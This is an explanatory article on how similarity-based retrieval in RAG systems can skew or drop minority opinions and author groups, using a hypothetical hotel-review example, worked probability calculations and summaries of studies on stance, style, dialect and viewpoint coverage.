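# Why similarity-based retrieval can leave minority viewpoints out of AI answers, and how fairness to author groups is measured

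## What happens when a retrieval system is asked what people think?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a computer fetches documents on the subject of a question, and a language model writes an answer from them. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the design, which pairs a retriever that selects passages of text with a generator that writes the answer. The model can then draw on material outside its training data, such as a company's files or last week's reviews, and readers can check the answer against its sources.

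Much of the work on RAG has focused on questions with a right answer. But companies now also run these systems over customer reviews, forums and social media, where users ask what guests, sellers or voters think. These opinion queries have no single correct answer. The language model bases its answer on only a handful of documents, which may not reflect the spread of opinion in the collection or the range of people who wrote it.

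*WARP* (Thakur, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Amazon, illustrates the problem with an imaginary hotel where 60% of reviewers are satisfied and 40% complain about noise. Suppose there are 1,000 reviews, 600 from satisfied guests and 400 from guests who complain about noise, and somebody asks, "What do guests think of this hotel?"

### From the reviews to the answer

Before anyone asks a question, the system splits the documents into chunks, whose size engineers measure in tokens (words or pieces of words). OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide gives a default of 800 tokens per chunk, with 400 tokens of overlap between neighbours. Most hotel reviews are shorter than that, and Thakur and colleagues did not split the reviews they used. When a long forum thread is split, one chunk can hold several people's views or only part of one person's.

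An embedding model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. One model in OpenAI's *Vector embeddings* guide produces lists of 1,536 numbers. The system stores the embeddings in an index that links each one to its original document, as AWS's *How content chunking works for knowledge bases* describes for Amazon's cloud service.

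When the question arrives, the same model embeds it too, and the system scores every chunk by its closeness to the question. The usual score is cosine similarity. *MUST-RAG* (2025), a question-answering system for music, applies it in the standard form:

$$\mathrm{sim}(q,d) = \frac{E(q)\cdot E(d)}{\lVert E(q)\rVert\,\lVert E(d)\rVert}$$

Here q is the question, d is a document, and E(·) is the embedding, a list of numbers. The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The bottom line is the product of the lists' lengths, where a length is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. The result is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. With toy embeddings of two numbers each, a question at (2, 1) scores 1 against a review at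 (4, 2) and 0.8 against a review at (1, 2).

Scoring text by meaning finds passages that word matching would miss. OpenAI's retrieval guide compares the question "When did we go to the moon?" with two sentences. One is about the first lunar landing in July 1969. It shares no words with the question but scores 65% on cosine similarity, the measure of closeness in meaning. The other, about eating a moon cake, scores 40% on shared words but only 28% on cosine similarity.

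For an opinion query, it matters what goes into the formula, which is one question and one document. The share of reviewers who hold a view appears nowhere in it, and neither do the other documents that the system is about to pick. (Thakur and colleagues argue that the ranking favours the majority all the same.)

The system sorts the chunks by score and keeps the k highest, called the top-k. OpenAI's service keeps ten by default and allows up to 50. Amazon's returns up to five by default, according to AWS. With k at ten, the language model reads 1% of the hotel's reviews. A proportional sample of ten would contain six reviews from satisfied guests and four complaints, but the system doesn't select reviews to match that proportion.

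Some systems also run a keyword search and merge its ranking with the similarity ranking, using adjustable weights. This helps when the exact name of a product or policy matters. It helps less with a broad question about a hotel, because a review that reads "Couldn't sleep, traffic all night" may share no words with the question.

In the last step, the language model writes the answer one token at a time, basing each token on the question, the k retrieved chunks and the text so far. Developers can ask for balance in the prompt. Thakur and colleagues, for example, instructed the model to rely only on the documents provided and to represent opinions proportionally, including minority views. But the model can follow that instruction only for the reviews it receives. If nine of the ten retrieved reviews are positive, a faithful summary will report near-unanimous approval. Every sentence will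 trace back to a real review, but the reader won't learn that two in five reviewers complained.

### When more evidence leaves people disagreeing

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions* (Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues, 2026) compares asking for the corporate tax rate in the United States with asking what small business owners think of current tax policy. Documents may disagree about the rate because some are outdated or wrong, but reading more of them will narrow the possibilities to one value. Reading more about the owners' views gives a steadier picture of how they are divided without resolving their disagreement.

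In the hotel example, assume the reviews are random draws from the guests who write them. The usual 95% margin of error on the share that complain of noise is then about 30 percentage points either way after ten reviews, and about three after 1,000. But even after a million more reviews, the chance that the next one complains of noise would still be 40%.

Statisticians call uncertainty epistemic when it comes from a lack of knowledge, like the 30-point margin, and aleatoric when it comes from variation in the thing itself, like the guests' disagreement. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, explains that someone who knew the exact distribution would have no epistemic uncertainty left, even though several outcomes would still be possible.

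Agrawal and colleagues write the contrast as two limits. Let θ be the unknown state of the world and D the collection of documents. As D grows,

$$P(\theta \mid D) \to \delta(\theta-\theta^{*}) \ \text{ for a factual query,} \qquad P(\theta \mid D) \to P_{\text{pop}}(\theta) \ \text{ for an opinion query.}$$

The first expression puts all the probability on the one true value θ*. The second converges to the distribution of opinion in the population. From this they derive the design rule that retrieval for facts should reduce entropy (a measure of how spread out a distribution is), while retrieval for opinions should preserve it.

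The second limit holds if θ stands for the opinion of one person drawn from the population. If θ instead stood for the share of guests who complain, the more usual choice in statistics, the probability would collapse onto a single value here too, 40%. Agrawal and colleagues allow for this when they add that opinion queries also carry epistemic uncertainty about the population's distribution, which retrieval ought to reduce. A good system therefore estimates the split in opinion with more certainty, without changing the split.

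The boundary between the two uncertainties isn't fixed either. *JUCAL* points out that measuring something extra can shrink the aleatoric part. If the reviews recorded which rooms face the street, much of the disagreement about noise might turn out to be a difference between rooms, and saying so would be more useful than answering "60/40". *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) goes further and argues that the classification depends on the definitions and the class of models one chooses. Factual and opinion queries also overlap. A seller who asks a forum's search tool for the shipping rates on small parcels may get both the official schedule and other sellers' complaints about the last increase, and similarity alone does not distinguish them.

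Developers mostly test retrieval systems on facts. Agrawal and colleagues audited 36 evaluation datasets published between 2013 and 2025 and found one, OpinioRAG, that tests opinion synthesis (summarising many people's views). Two others, PIR and BERDS, test whether a retriever returns different viewpoints, but not whether it returns them in the right proportions. The full table also gives a "partial" mark to TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Some newer datasets treat disagreement as a defect. RAGuard, for example, uses Reddit discussions as a source of misinformation that systems should resist.

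The audit's headline number is a little too stark, because the auditors assigned the labels themselves while arguing for a new approach, and the 36 include general exams such as MMLU and ARC, which don't test opinions. The count is good evidence of what the field has measured, but it doesn't show how often working systems misreport opinion.

### Where views get lost

A guest's view has to pass through three layers to reach the reader, and it can fall out at any of them.

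The first is who writes at all. Thakur and colleagues note that people with strong experiences, good or bad, are over-represented among reviewers, and that some groups never write. More reviews from the same site may not help. Young (2026) proved in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that some epistemic uncertainty remains however much data the usual source provides, and can be removed only with data from another source. In Young's construction, every available observation is a coin flip unrelated to the quantity of interest, while one observation from a second source reveals that quantity exactly. Even if a small fraction η of the observations comes from the second source, a sample of n provides almost no information unless η is at least about 1/n. The theorem is about prediction in general, and reviews are a milder case, since what some guests write usually gives some hint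 of what others think. Still, if night-shift workers who sleep at the hotel by day never post, a short survey at checkout would reveal more about their view than another 10,000 reviews.

The second layer is retrieval, which selects ten of the 1,000 reviews. The third is the answer, where the model may omit something from those ten. Hu, Tandon and Arora (2026) found in *DIVERGE* that retrieving more varied documents does not by itself produce more varied answers. They measured variety across repeated answers to the same question, so their result is only indirect evidence about whether a single answer leaves out a particular complaint.

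The result is easy to misread when these layers are confused. Suppose (the figures are invented) that 10,000 guests stayed at the hotel and noise bothered 2,000 of them, or 20%. Annoyed guests are more likely to write reviews, so 400 of those 2,000 posted one, compared with 600 of the other 8,000. That gives the 40% in the collection. Now suppose the top ten results include two complaints. That 20% is half the complaints' share of the reviews, but it matches the share of guests who were bothered, because the retrieval error happens to cancel the overrepresentation of complaints in the reviews. If the model then writes that guests love the place, the reader will think noise bothered almost no one.

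Judging whether proportions are fair therefore requires a target distribution, the share of each opinion that the retrieved documents should match. Agrawal and colleagues estimate theirs from the collection, which they treat as a sample of the population, though they acknowledge that it may be biased. Thakur and colleagues also use the collection by default, but their method accepts an outside target such as a survey. Matching the reviews in the collection corrects only the distortion that retrieval adds, and Thakur and colleagues warn that matching a biased collection faithfully "can lend false authority" to the summary.

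Fixing a later layer also cannot recover what an earlier layer dropped. A model might infer from its training that city hotels are noisy, but it has no evidence that a particular hotel is noisy unless it receives a review about noise.

### Rare opinions and small groups

The word "minority" covers two different things in this subject. A minority viewpoint is an opinion that appears in a small share of the relevant documents, whoever wrote them. A minority author group is a small set of authors who share some trait, whatever they think. Suppose 100 of the hotel's reviewers came from abroad, and the opinions fell like this:

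| Reviewers | Satisfied | Complain of noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From abroad | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Domestic | 520 | 380 | 900 |
| All | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The guests from abroad are a small group, and most of them hold the majority opinion. Ten retrieved reviews could match the 60/40 split of opinion exactly without including any of these guests. Another ten could come from one guest from abroad and nine domestic guests, all satisfied, which would represent both groups but omit the complaint. Representing both opinions and representing both groups can even conflict. Replacing a randomly chosen domestic review with a randomly chosen one from abroad lowers the chance that the review in that position mentions noise from 42% to 20%.

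Off-topic documents can also inflate a count of author groups. If the system mistakenly fetched a review of a different hotel by a guest from abroad, the count would go up, but the answer would gain no information about the hotel in question.

Author groups are either demographic, sharing a trait such as region or gender, or experiential, sharing a history or situation such as years in business or firm size. Agrawal and colleagues studied a forum for online sellers and used a language model to label posts with the seller's revenue band, length of time selling, and region. The first two are experiential, and they may well matter more than region on a question about fees, since the same charge affects a new shop and an established one differently.

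Thakur and colleagues tested six questions on each topic: two broad ones, two that asked only for complaints or only for praise, and two that compared groups, such as new and experienced sellers. Ten complaints would be a good basis for answering a question about complaints, whatever the overall split. But if someone asks whether guests from abroad and domestic guests feel differently about the noise, the retrieved reviews have to show the split within each group. The overall 60/40 figure doesn't show that, and ten reviews drawn in proportion would include only one guest from abroad.

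## Why can ranking by similarity favour some opinions over others?

If satisfied reviews and complaints score alike, the top ten works like a random draw, and the satisfied 60% of the hotel's reviewers get six of the ten places on average. Thakur and colleagues write that similarity scoring "favors the dominant cluster", which here would mean giving satisfied guests more than six places on average. That happens only if their reviews also tend to score higher than complaints.

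### Ten reviews are a small sample

Even a random draw often loses an opinion. Suppose 50 of the hotel's 1,000 reviews, or 5%, say that the lifts are too narrow for a wheelchair. Any one review has a 95% chance of not mentioning the lifts, so the chance that ten random reviews all leave them out is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60.$$

The chance is 77% with the five reviews that Amazon's service returns by default, and it falls to about 36% with 20. The system would need 59 reviews to bring it below 5%.

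Common views rarely vanish like this, but their share can change a lot. If 40% of reviewers complain of noise, ten random reviews will include no noise complaints only 0.6% of the time. They will include two or fewer 17% of the time, and a faithful summary would then make the noise sound at most half as common as it is. A small set also can't represent a small share accurately. Complaints about the lifts must fill either none of the ten places or at least one, so they are either missing or at least twice as prominent as they should be.

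Random sampling does not systematically favour any opinion, since over many hotels it shows too many noise complaints about as often as too few. A similarity ranking, however, gives everyone who types the same question the same ten reviews, so a view left out of those ten stays out until somebody rephrases the question or the collection changes. The ten may also give the reader less information than ten random reviews would, because texts similar to the same question tend to resemble each other. If five of them are near-copies of the other five, the reader has in effect a sample of five, and the chance of missing any mention of the lifts is back to 77%.

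### Small gaps in score become large gaps at the top

Now suppose that the minority's reviews tend to score lower. In this made-up example, a collection holds 1,000 reviews, 800 with the majority view and 200 with the minority view. The majority's scores follow a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the minority's follow the same curve with its mean shifted to −0.5. (The units don't matter, because only the order of the reviews does.) The gap is modest, since a random minority review would still outscore a random majority review 36% of the time.

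The system keeps the top 1%, which is ten reviews. Write Q(x) for the share of a standard normal curve that lies above x. The cutoff score t then has to satisfy

$$0.8\,Q(t) + 0.2\,Q(t+0.5) = 0.01,$$

which gives t ≈ 2.26. About 1.18% of majority reviews clear that bar, or 9.4 of the 800. Only 0.29% of minority reviews do, or 0.6 of the 200. So a view that makes up 20% of the collection gets about 6% of the places. The chance that it gets none at all is about 56%, against 11% in a random draw.

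The gap reduces the minority's share so much because the system selects from the tail of a normal curve, which thins out faster and faster away from the centre. The next table gives the minority's share of the reviews the system keeps when minority reviews make up 20% of the collection.

| Reviews kept | Minority scores 0.5 lower | Minority scores 0.5 higher |
|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 14% | 26% |
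| Top 10% | 9% | 36% |
| Top 1% | 6% | 48% |
| Top 0.1% | 4% | 57% |

The bottom row shows ten reviews retrieved out of 10,000. Collecting more reviews while keeping k at ten therefore makes the skew worse, although anyone used to opinion polls would expect the opposite. The right-hand column shows that the effect does not always favour the majority. If the minority's texts are closer to the question, they can make up nearly half of the answer even when the minority is only one-fifth of reviewers.

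Minority reviews can also be underrepresented when their average score equals that of the others. If their scores vary a fifth less, their share of the top 1% drops to about 5%, because fewer of them score high enough. Ranking by similarity distorts the shares only where score and viewpoint are related, and only their relationship near the cutoff matters.

Thakur and colleagues did not measure that relation directly. In all three collections they tested, the opinions in the retrieved sets differed from the target, but only 27% to 43% of the retrieved documents discussed the subject of the question. Off-topic documents could explain much of the difference without any bias towards the majority. A direct test would be to label the documents about one hotel by opinion and compare the scores of the two sides. An operator whose collection is already labelled could do this in an afternoon.

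### Same topic, opposite opinions

Similarity scores could depend on viewpoint if the embedding places praise and complaints in different regions. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that it often doesn't, because two documents with opposing views on a topic may use similar vocabulary and end up close together.

In *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026) tested how well embedding models distinguish arguments for a claim from arguments against it when the query specifies a side. Each query combined an instruction, such as "Find statements rejecting", with a claim. The collection held arguments for and against many claims. For each query, the researchers checked as many top results as there were correct arguments, for example the top four if there were four.

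The researchers tested their three models on 71 claims they had set aside for this purpose. More than 99% of the results from the best model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, concerned the right claim, but 39.7% of them took the wrong side. The collection held 295 supporting and 303 attacking arguments for these claims, so if the instruction had no effect, about half the results would have taken the wrong side. The two older models came close to that. Excluding off-topic results, about 46% of Instructor-XL's results and 48% of BGE-Large's took the wrong side.

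To see why, the researchers deleted words from the queries one at a time and recorded how much the similarity scores changed. Deleting the stance word ("rejecting", for example) raised Qwen's score for the similarity between the query and wrong-side arguments by only 0.036 on average. About three quarters of the total change came from deleting the words of the claim.

Developers often add a reranker, a second model that reads the query and each document together and reorders the results. Qwen's own off-the-shelf reranker lowered the stance error only from 39.7% to 38.5%. Sparacino and colleagues reduced the error to 2% by fine-tuning the embedding model instead. They trained it on sets of three texts (a query, an argument on the requested side and an argument on the other side of the same claim) to move the first argument closer to the query and the second further away. When they then used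 the off-the-shelf reranker to reorder the fine-tuned model's results, the error rose back to 35.3%.

The training also made the model less precise about topic. On another 150 claims, with arguments that GPT-5 had generated, the share of results that took the requested side of the wrong claim rose from 5.6% to 12.9%. Sparacino and colleagues call this topical collapse. The model had learned to give words like "refuting" so much weight that it matched the subject less reliably. Overall, the training still helped, as correct results on the same claims rose from 62.8% to 84.9%. Adding off-topic examples to the training, along with arguments that reversed the stance in nearly the same words, restored some of the lost precision.

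When a user asks a neutral question such as "What do guests think about the noise?", an embedding that doesn't distinguish "the rooms are quiet" from "the rooms are noisy" gives both kinds of review the same scores on average. The top ten is then again something like a random draw, with random errors in both directions, so the 39.7% is not evidence that similarity search systematically leaves out minority opinions. This blindness to stance does hurt a user who asks only for complaints, because much of what comes back will be praise.

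Two common worries about retrieval therefore conflict. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that opposing opinions may sit close together in the embedding. The closer they are, the less of a separate majority cluster there is for the score to favour. Ranking tilts towards the majority only if the embedding separates the opinions at least partly and the question lands nearer the majority's side. Partial separation is plausible, since Qwen did better than chance, and where the question lands depends on its wording.

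### Reviews that echo the question

Suppose a forum for online sellers gets the question "What do sellers think of the referral fee increase?" One post reads "The referral fee increase is reasonable given the extra traffic." Another reads "They're bleeding us dry again." Both posts answer the question, but the first repeats the phrase "referral fee increase", which is likely to raise its similarity score.

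Embeddings largely capture meaning regardless of wording, but retrieval models can easily learn to favour shared words as well, because developers train them on questions paired with relevant passages, which tend to use the same words. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* with pairs of documents that both contained the answer but differed in one surface feature. For the question "When was Seyhun born?", one document spelled the architect's name "Seyhun" and the other "Houshang Seyhoun". Across 250 questions, the retrievers gave higher scores to the version that matched the question's wording. They also favoured documents that were shorter, put the relevant sentence first or repeated the name.

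In *Masking or Mitigating?*, Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) tested six retrievers for these four preferences and found a statistically significant preference in 21 of the 24 combinations. The preference for short documents was the strongest. When they had a language model rewrite each question before the search, as many systems already do, their average measure of bias fell by 54%.

That figure is less reassuring than it seems because it is a t-statistic, which divides the average difference in score by the noise around it. Goyal and colleagues traced the improvement from simple rewriting to greater variance in the scores, so part of the fall reflects more noise rather than a weaker preference. A t-statistic also measures how reliably a preference appears, not how many places a document drops in the ranking because of it. Both teams used factual questions about named people, places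 and works, mostly with retrievers from 2021 to 2023, so their results give reason to suspect a similar preference in today's opinion searches but don't establish one.

If the preferences do carry over, each could shift the balance of opinion regardless of how many people hold each view. A preference for short texts would favour "Great stay, lovely staff" over a long account of a sleepless night. A preference for early material would put guests at a disadvantage if they say something polite about the lobby before mentioning the traffic. Literal matching would favour whichever side of the fee debate uses the fee's official name. On a seller forum, that might well be the critics, if they are the ones quoting the announcement. The direction of the shift therefore has to be checked for each collection.

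The questioner's political leaning can also affect the results. Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, built a collection of about 17,000 news articles, with equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning articles on every story. They generated 3,723 pairs of questions, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning question about the same story from the same angle. For a report on raising the minimum wage, the left-leaning question asked whether the rise was a fair way to reduce inequality, and the right-leaning one asked whether it would distribute job losses unfairly. All six retrievers, including one that only matches keywords, returned articles that leaned slightly towards the questioner's side.

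The effect was small. The gap between the paired questions ranged from 0.023 to 0.045, on a scale where an all-right set of articles scores 1 and an all-left set −1. In a top ten, that is like exchanging one left-leaning article for a right-leaning one in somewhere between one search in nine and one in four. It was also consistent, and on the paired questions it largely survived a statistical control for differences in vocabulary. Simple classifiers could usually recover a question's political side from its embedding alone, so the embeddings do carry information about slant, even if it moves the ranking only a little. (Other researchers have measured a preference for texts that support the claim in the query, which Agrawal and colleagues put at about 58.5% in one benchmark.)

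### Whose writing ranks lower

If wording affects rank, a person's writing style might too. In that case, the exclusion of some opinions would be linked to the exclusion of some author groups. Text that a seller writes in slang, a regional dialect or a second language could rank lower, regardless of the seller's opinion of the fee.

The most direct test of writing style is in *Writing Style Matters* (Cao, 2024). Cao had GPT-4o rewrite Wikipedia passages in nine styles, then ranked the ten versions of each passage, including the original, by their similarity to a question the passage answered. A fair model would give every style the same average rank. Among the rewrites of about the original length, the informal one, full of emojis, abbreviations and internet slang, ranked lowest with most of the newer embedding models. Casual, personal and emotive rewrites also ranked low, while plain, simple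 prose and the original encyclopaedia text ranked highest.

Online reviews look much more like the styles that ranked lower. But Cao also rewrote the questions, and when a question contained emojis and slang, most models ranked the passage written that way highest. Much of the penalty therefore seems to come from a mismatch in style between question and document. That matters for a company's search tool, where an analyst is likely to type a neatly written question about informal posts. Three models did not adapt to the question's style. One always ranked the original Wikipedia text highest, and the other two, whose training data included text from language models, always ranked the plain rewrite highest.

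The test is a limited guide to how retrieval ranks real authors' writing. The slang GPT-4o produced is not how any particular group of people writes. The emotive rewrites were also longer than the originals, so the preference for short documents may explain part of their low rank. And the test ranked each passage only against other versions of itself. In a real collection, documents may differ much more in content than in style, in which case style would affect the order only of documents whose content matches the query about equally well.

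The clearest evidence on dialect concerns the people asking questions. Tang and colleagues took 4,999 patients' questions from a medical website, made three versions of each with features of African American Language, and had six retrievers search 112,165 doctors' replies for the original answer. They scored each retriever by averaging one divided by the answer's rank, so first place counts as 1 and second place as 0.5. All six scored lower on the dialect versions, by between 0.023 and 0.051. The gap tended to be larger for real questions in the dialect, but those came from different patients with different complaints. The artificial versions also contained some errors that no speaker would make. Translating the dialect questions into mainstream English before the search did not close the gap.

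Tang and colleagues did not test whether a dialect review is at a disadvantage under a mainstream question, as a dialect question is among mainstream replies. It would be reasonable to expect this, because cosine similarity gives the same result whichever text comes first, but evidence in *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) points the other way. Yang compared tweets in the same dialect with people's rewrites of them in standard American English. One recent embedding model gave the matched pairs an average similarity of 0.92, against 0.41 for unrelated documents. For machine-made dialect versions of other texts, the similarity was above 0.98. On this evidence, the model mostly represents the two versions as having the same meaning.

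Yet a similarity of 0.92, which corresponds to an angle of about 23 degrees between the two versions, is compatible with a real loss of rank. If the standard version scores 0.5 against a question, the dialect version could, from geometry alone, score anything from 0.12 to 0.80. The actual difference would usually be far smaller, but even a small one can lower a text's rank when many documents have similar scores. When Yang swapped or inserted random letters in the standard tweets to imitate typing errors, the similarity stayed at about 0.95, so the dialect moved the embedding a little further than the typos did. Somebody would have to put both versions into a collection and search it to find out how that shift affects rank.

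There is even less evidence on English written by second-language speakers, and the nearest findings concern documents in different languages. *All Languages Matter* (2026) describes rerankers that over-prefer documents in English and in the language of the question, and a training method that reduces this bias. On a forum where sellers post in several languages, the bias would lower the ranking of posts from whole regions. But it is little evidence of how rerankers treat a seller in Shenzhen who posts in fluent but slightly unusual English.

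Training can also change which writing style a retriever favours. Several studies have found that retrievers rank text from language models above human text with the same meaning. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) treats this as an inherent flaw and suggests that retrievers overrate text with low perplexity, which is text that a language model finds predictable. But Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, tested retrievers before and after their final training and found that the ranking could change. On one set of scientific claims, the retriever Contriever at first ranked the correct human passage top for 27.7% of queries and its AI rewrite top for 22.7%. After training on MS MARCO, a widely used set of search questions and relevant passages, the figures were 24.0% and 31.0%. Perplexity, measured with the retrievers themselves, predicted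 relevance hardly better than chance.

Xion and Nejdl's argument is stronger, because a flaw inherent in the method should not reverse when only the training data change. A finding about slang or dialect in one embedding model therefore may not hold for another, and an operator who switches models may change whose posts rank highest without noticing.

The losses may be partly recoverable. *Out of Style* (2025), which tested rewritten questions, reports that the correct documents mostly slipped to lower ranks rather than disappearing from the results, and that the gap narrowed as the number of retrieved documents (k) grew. If a document's style has the same effect as a question's, a larger initial set of results would still contain many of the texts that miss the top ten.

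None of these experiments measures every step from a group of real authors, through their style and rank, to the opinions that are lost when they are left out. The hotel example shows why each step needs its own measurement. Suppose the 100 guests from abroad write in a way that lowers their scores by half a standard deviation, whatever their opinion. Under the same normal curves as before, their share of the top 1% falls from 10% to about 2.6%, so most top tens would include none of them. But they complain of noise less often than domestic guests do, so the expected share of complaints in the top ten would rise only slightly, from 40% to just under 42%. Someone who checked only the split of opinion would conclude that the retrieval was working well.

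## Does the retrieved set contain every viewpoint?

The simplest way to test a retrieved set is to list the viewpoints people hold on a question and check that each one appears at least once. Researchers call this coverage. One sentence in one review is enough for a viewpoint to count, yet the best retriever in the main test of this kind achieved full coverage for only about 40% of questions.

### Counting viewpoints

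Suppose the hotel's guests hold two views about sleeping there, that the rooms are quiet and that they are noisy, and the system retrieves five reviews. The recall of viewpoints is the fraction of the listed views that appear in the top k:

$$\text{recall@}k = \frac{\text{listed viewpoints that appear in the top } k}{m}$$

where m is the number of viewpoints on the list. MRecall@k is stricter. It is 1 if the top k contain all m viewpoints and 0 if they miss any. (If the list is longer than k, the top k need to contain only k of them.) The average over many questions is the share of questions with full coverage. Precision@k is the fraction of the k documents that express any viewpoint on the list, so it measures relevance and ignores variety.

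| Views in the five reviews | Precision@5 | Recall@5 | MRecall@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five quiet | 100% | 50% | 0 |
| Four quiet, one noisy | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| One quiet, one noisy, three about breakfast only | 40% | 100% | 1 |

In the first row every review answers the question, so precision is perfect, but the reader never hears about the noise.

Recall and MRecall are easy to confuse. If each question has two views, an MRecall of 40% means that the retrieved sets for 40% of questions contain both views. The sets for the other 60% may contain one view or neither, so recall can be anywhere between 40% and 70%.

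Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Relevance*, devised a measure called p-Recall for searches that name the side they want. One search might ask for reviews that call the rooms quiet, and another for reviews that call them noisy. Each search succeeds if a document marked in advance as correct appears in the top k. For a set Q of questions, where question r has a set of sides P_r,

$$p\text{-Recall@}k = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{r \in Q}\frac{1}{|P_r|}\sum_{p \in P_r}\text{success}(r,p,k).$$

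The inner average is the success rate over the sides of one question, and the outer one averages over questions. A system that finds the quiet review but not the noisy one scores 0.5. A system can get a high score without distinguishing the sides. If both searches return the same five reviews, and those include the correct document for each side, p-Recall is 1.

### Both sides were on the web, but often not in the top five

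Chen and Choi (2024), in *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives*, built a benchmark called BERDS to test whether retrieved documents cover the different viewpoints on a question. It has 3,208 questions, such as "Will ChatGPT do more harm than good?", with an average of 2.3 viewpoints each. The material came from a debate website, surveys of Americans and a dataset of opposing arguments. GPT-4 wrote many of the questions and viewpoints, and a manual check of 60 examples found minor errors in two.

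The retrievers searched three collections of 100-word passages. The first two were Wikipedia, with 22 million passages, and Sphere, a snapshot of the web with 906 million. For the third, Chen and Choi ran each question through Google and split the pages it returned into about 4,500 passages per question. Nobody had marked which passages expressed which views, so Chen and Choi trained a language model, Mistral-7B, to judge whether a passage contained a given viewpoint.

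The best retriever was NV-Embed-v2, which topped a public ranking of embedding models in October 2024. When it searched Sphere, 67% of the passages in its top-five results expressed a listed viewpoint, but only 39.5% of the top-five sets contained every listed viewpoint. To check whether the collections contained the missing viewpoints, Chen and Choi pooled the top 100 passages from each of the other retrievers and calculated MRecall for the whole pool.

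| Collection | MRecall, top five from NV-Embed-v2 | MRecall, pooled top 100s |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 17.9% | 62.7% |
| Google results | 35.4% | 81.0% |
| Sphere | 39.5% | 89.2% |

The web snapshot seems to have contained every listed view for about nine in ten questions. Wikipedia was often missing some, which is unsurprising for an encyclopaedia meant to be neutral.

These numbers depend on the judge, which was not very accurate. Chen and Choi labelled 542 pairs of passages and viewpoints, and the judge scored 62% against their labels on F1, which combines the share of its positive verdicts that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. People also found the task hard. On the 176 pairs that two people labelled, Cohen's kappa was 0.56, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, and one person's labels had an F1 of 65.8% against the other's.

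Going by the published percentages, the judge recognised about 55 of the 91 pairs in which the passage did contain the viewpoint, and wrongly accepted about 31 of the other 451. Misses matter most in a set of five, where there may be no second passage with the same view, while false alarms matter most in a pool of several hundred, where one is enough to credit a view that no passage expresses. Both errors therefore probably exaggerate the gap between 39.5% and 89.2%. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because if false alarms were that common throughout the pools, the Wikipedia pool would also have scored close to 100%.

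Irrelevant passages don't fully explain the low score either. If every question had two sides, and each of the five passages independently had a 67% chance of expressing a view, with both sides equally likely, the top five would contain both sides about 75% of the time. Even if all the irrelevant passages fell on the same third of the questions, the figure would be 63%. The actual top fives were therefore more one-sided than they would have been if each relevant passage's side were random.

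The ranking may not be the cause of that. If nine in ten relevant web passages take the same side, five random ones will include both sides only 41% of the time, almost exactly NV-Embed-v2's rate. Chen and Choi did not measure how opinion on the web divides on each question, so we can't tell from their result whether the retriever favours one side or the web itself is one-sided.

### The side the question states

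Chen and Choi also found that when the top five results contained only one of two opposing views, it was more often the supporting view, which agrees with the statement in the question. For the ChatGPT question, that is the view that ChatGPT will do more harm than good.

Chen and Choi then replaced the questions with plain statements that supported or opposed a view. With every retriever they tested, the top five results from Wikipedia shifted towards the side the statement took. The other two collections showed the same trend, except with one older retriever, DPR. They call this retriever sycophancy, by analogy with chatbots that tell users what they want to hear. But a retriever ranks texts by similarity, and a text that agrees with a statement tends to resemble it.

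The size of the effect is harder to judge than its direction because the researchers measured lean as (p − n)/p, where p and n are the percentages of retrieved documents that contain the supporting and the opposing view. If 40% support and 10% oppose, the score is 0.75. If 10% support and 40% oppose, the score is −3, so a lean towards opposition looks much larger than an equal lean towards support.

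Zhao and colleagues had better control over what there was to find. Their benchmark, PIR, adapts six existing datasets, one of which has equal numbers of texts for and against various claims. They searched that dataset with queries that stated the claim but did not ask for a side. Depending on the retriever, between 55.5% and 66.1% of the relevant texts found supported the claim. (The 58.5% that Agrawal and colleagues cite comes from this test.) The highest figure was for Contriever, which also did badly when the query named a side, finding the correct text only about a tenth of the time. The other retrievers were between 55% and 60%, so at most six of ten relevant texts would support the claim, one more than in an even split.

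Because the collection was balanced, the lean must come from the retrievers. The result isn't evidence of a bias towards the majority, because the collection had no majority, and BERDS doesn't provide that evidence either. Both studies show a lean towards agreement with the question, which can help a minority as easily as hurt it. In the hotel example, where 40% of reviewers complain of noise, a guest who types "Is this hotel noisy?" would tend to get more of the complaints, while one who types "Is this hotel quiet?" would tend to get more of the praise. Separating the two biases would require varying the wording of the question and the split of opinion independently.

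Agreement may not be the only source of imbalance. Zhao and colleagues also used topics to search PIR's balanced set of news articles from left-wing, right-wing and centrist media. A topic such as "terrorism" takes no side, yet right-wing media supplied between 38% and 67% of the relevant articles found, depending on the retriever, compared with a third in an even split. These percentages are weak evidence, because the retrievers did poorly on the news set and the percentages may be based on few articles.

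Retrievers favour the side a query states, but Sparacino and colleagues found that they often ignore an instruction about which side to find. Both results make sense if the words of the claim dominate the score. A search for "statements rejecting the claim that the rooms are noisy" still contains "the rooms are noisy", so a complaint about noise can match it well. Somebody who wants the other side would probably do better to state it outright ("the rooms are quiet") than to ask for objections.

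### Newer retrievers and search agents

The BERDS and PIR results for particular models are now mostly of historical interest, because the retrievers tested in PIR date from 2022 or earlier and the newest in BERDS is from 2024.

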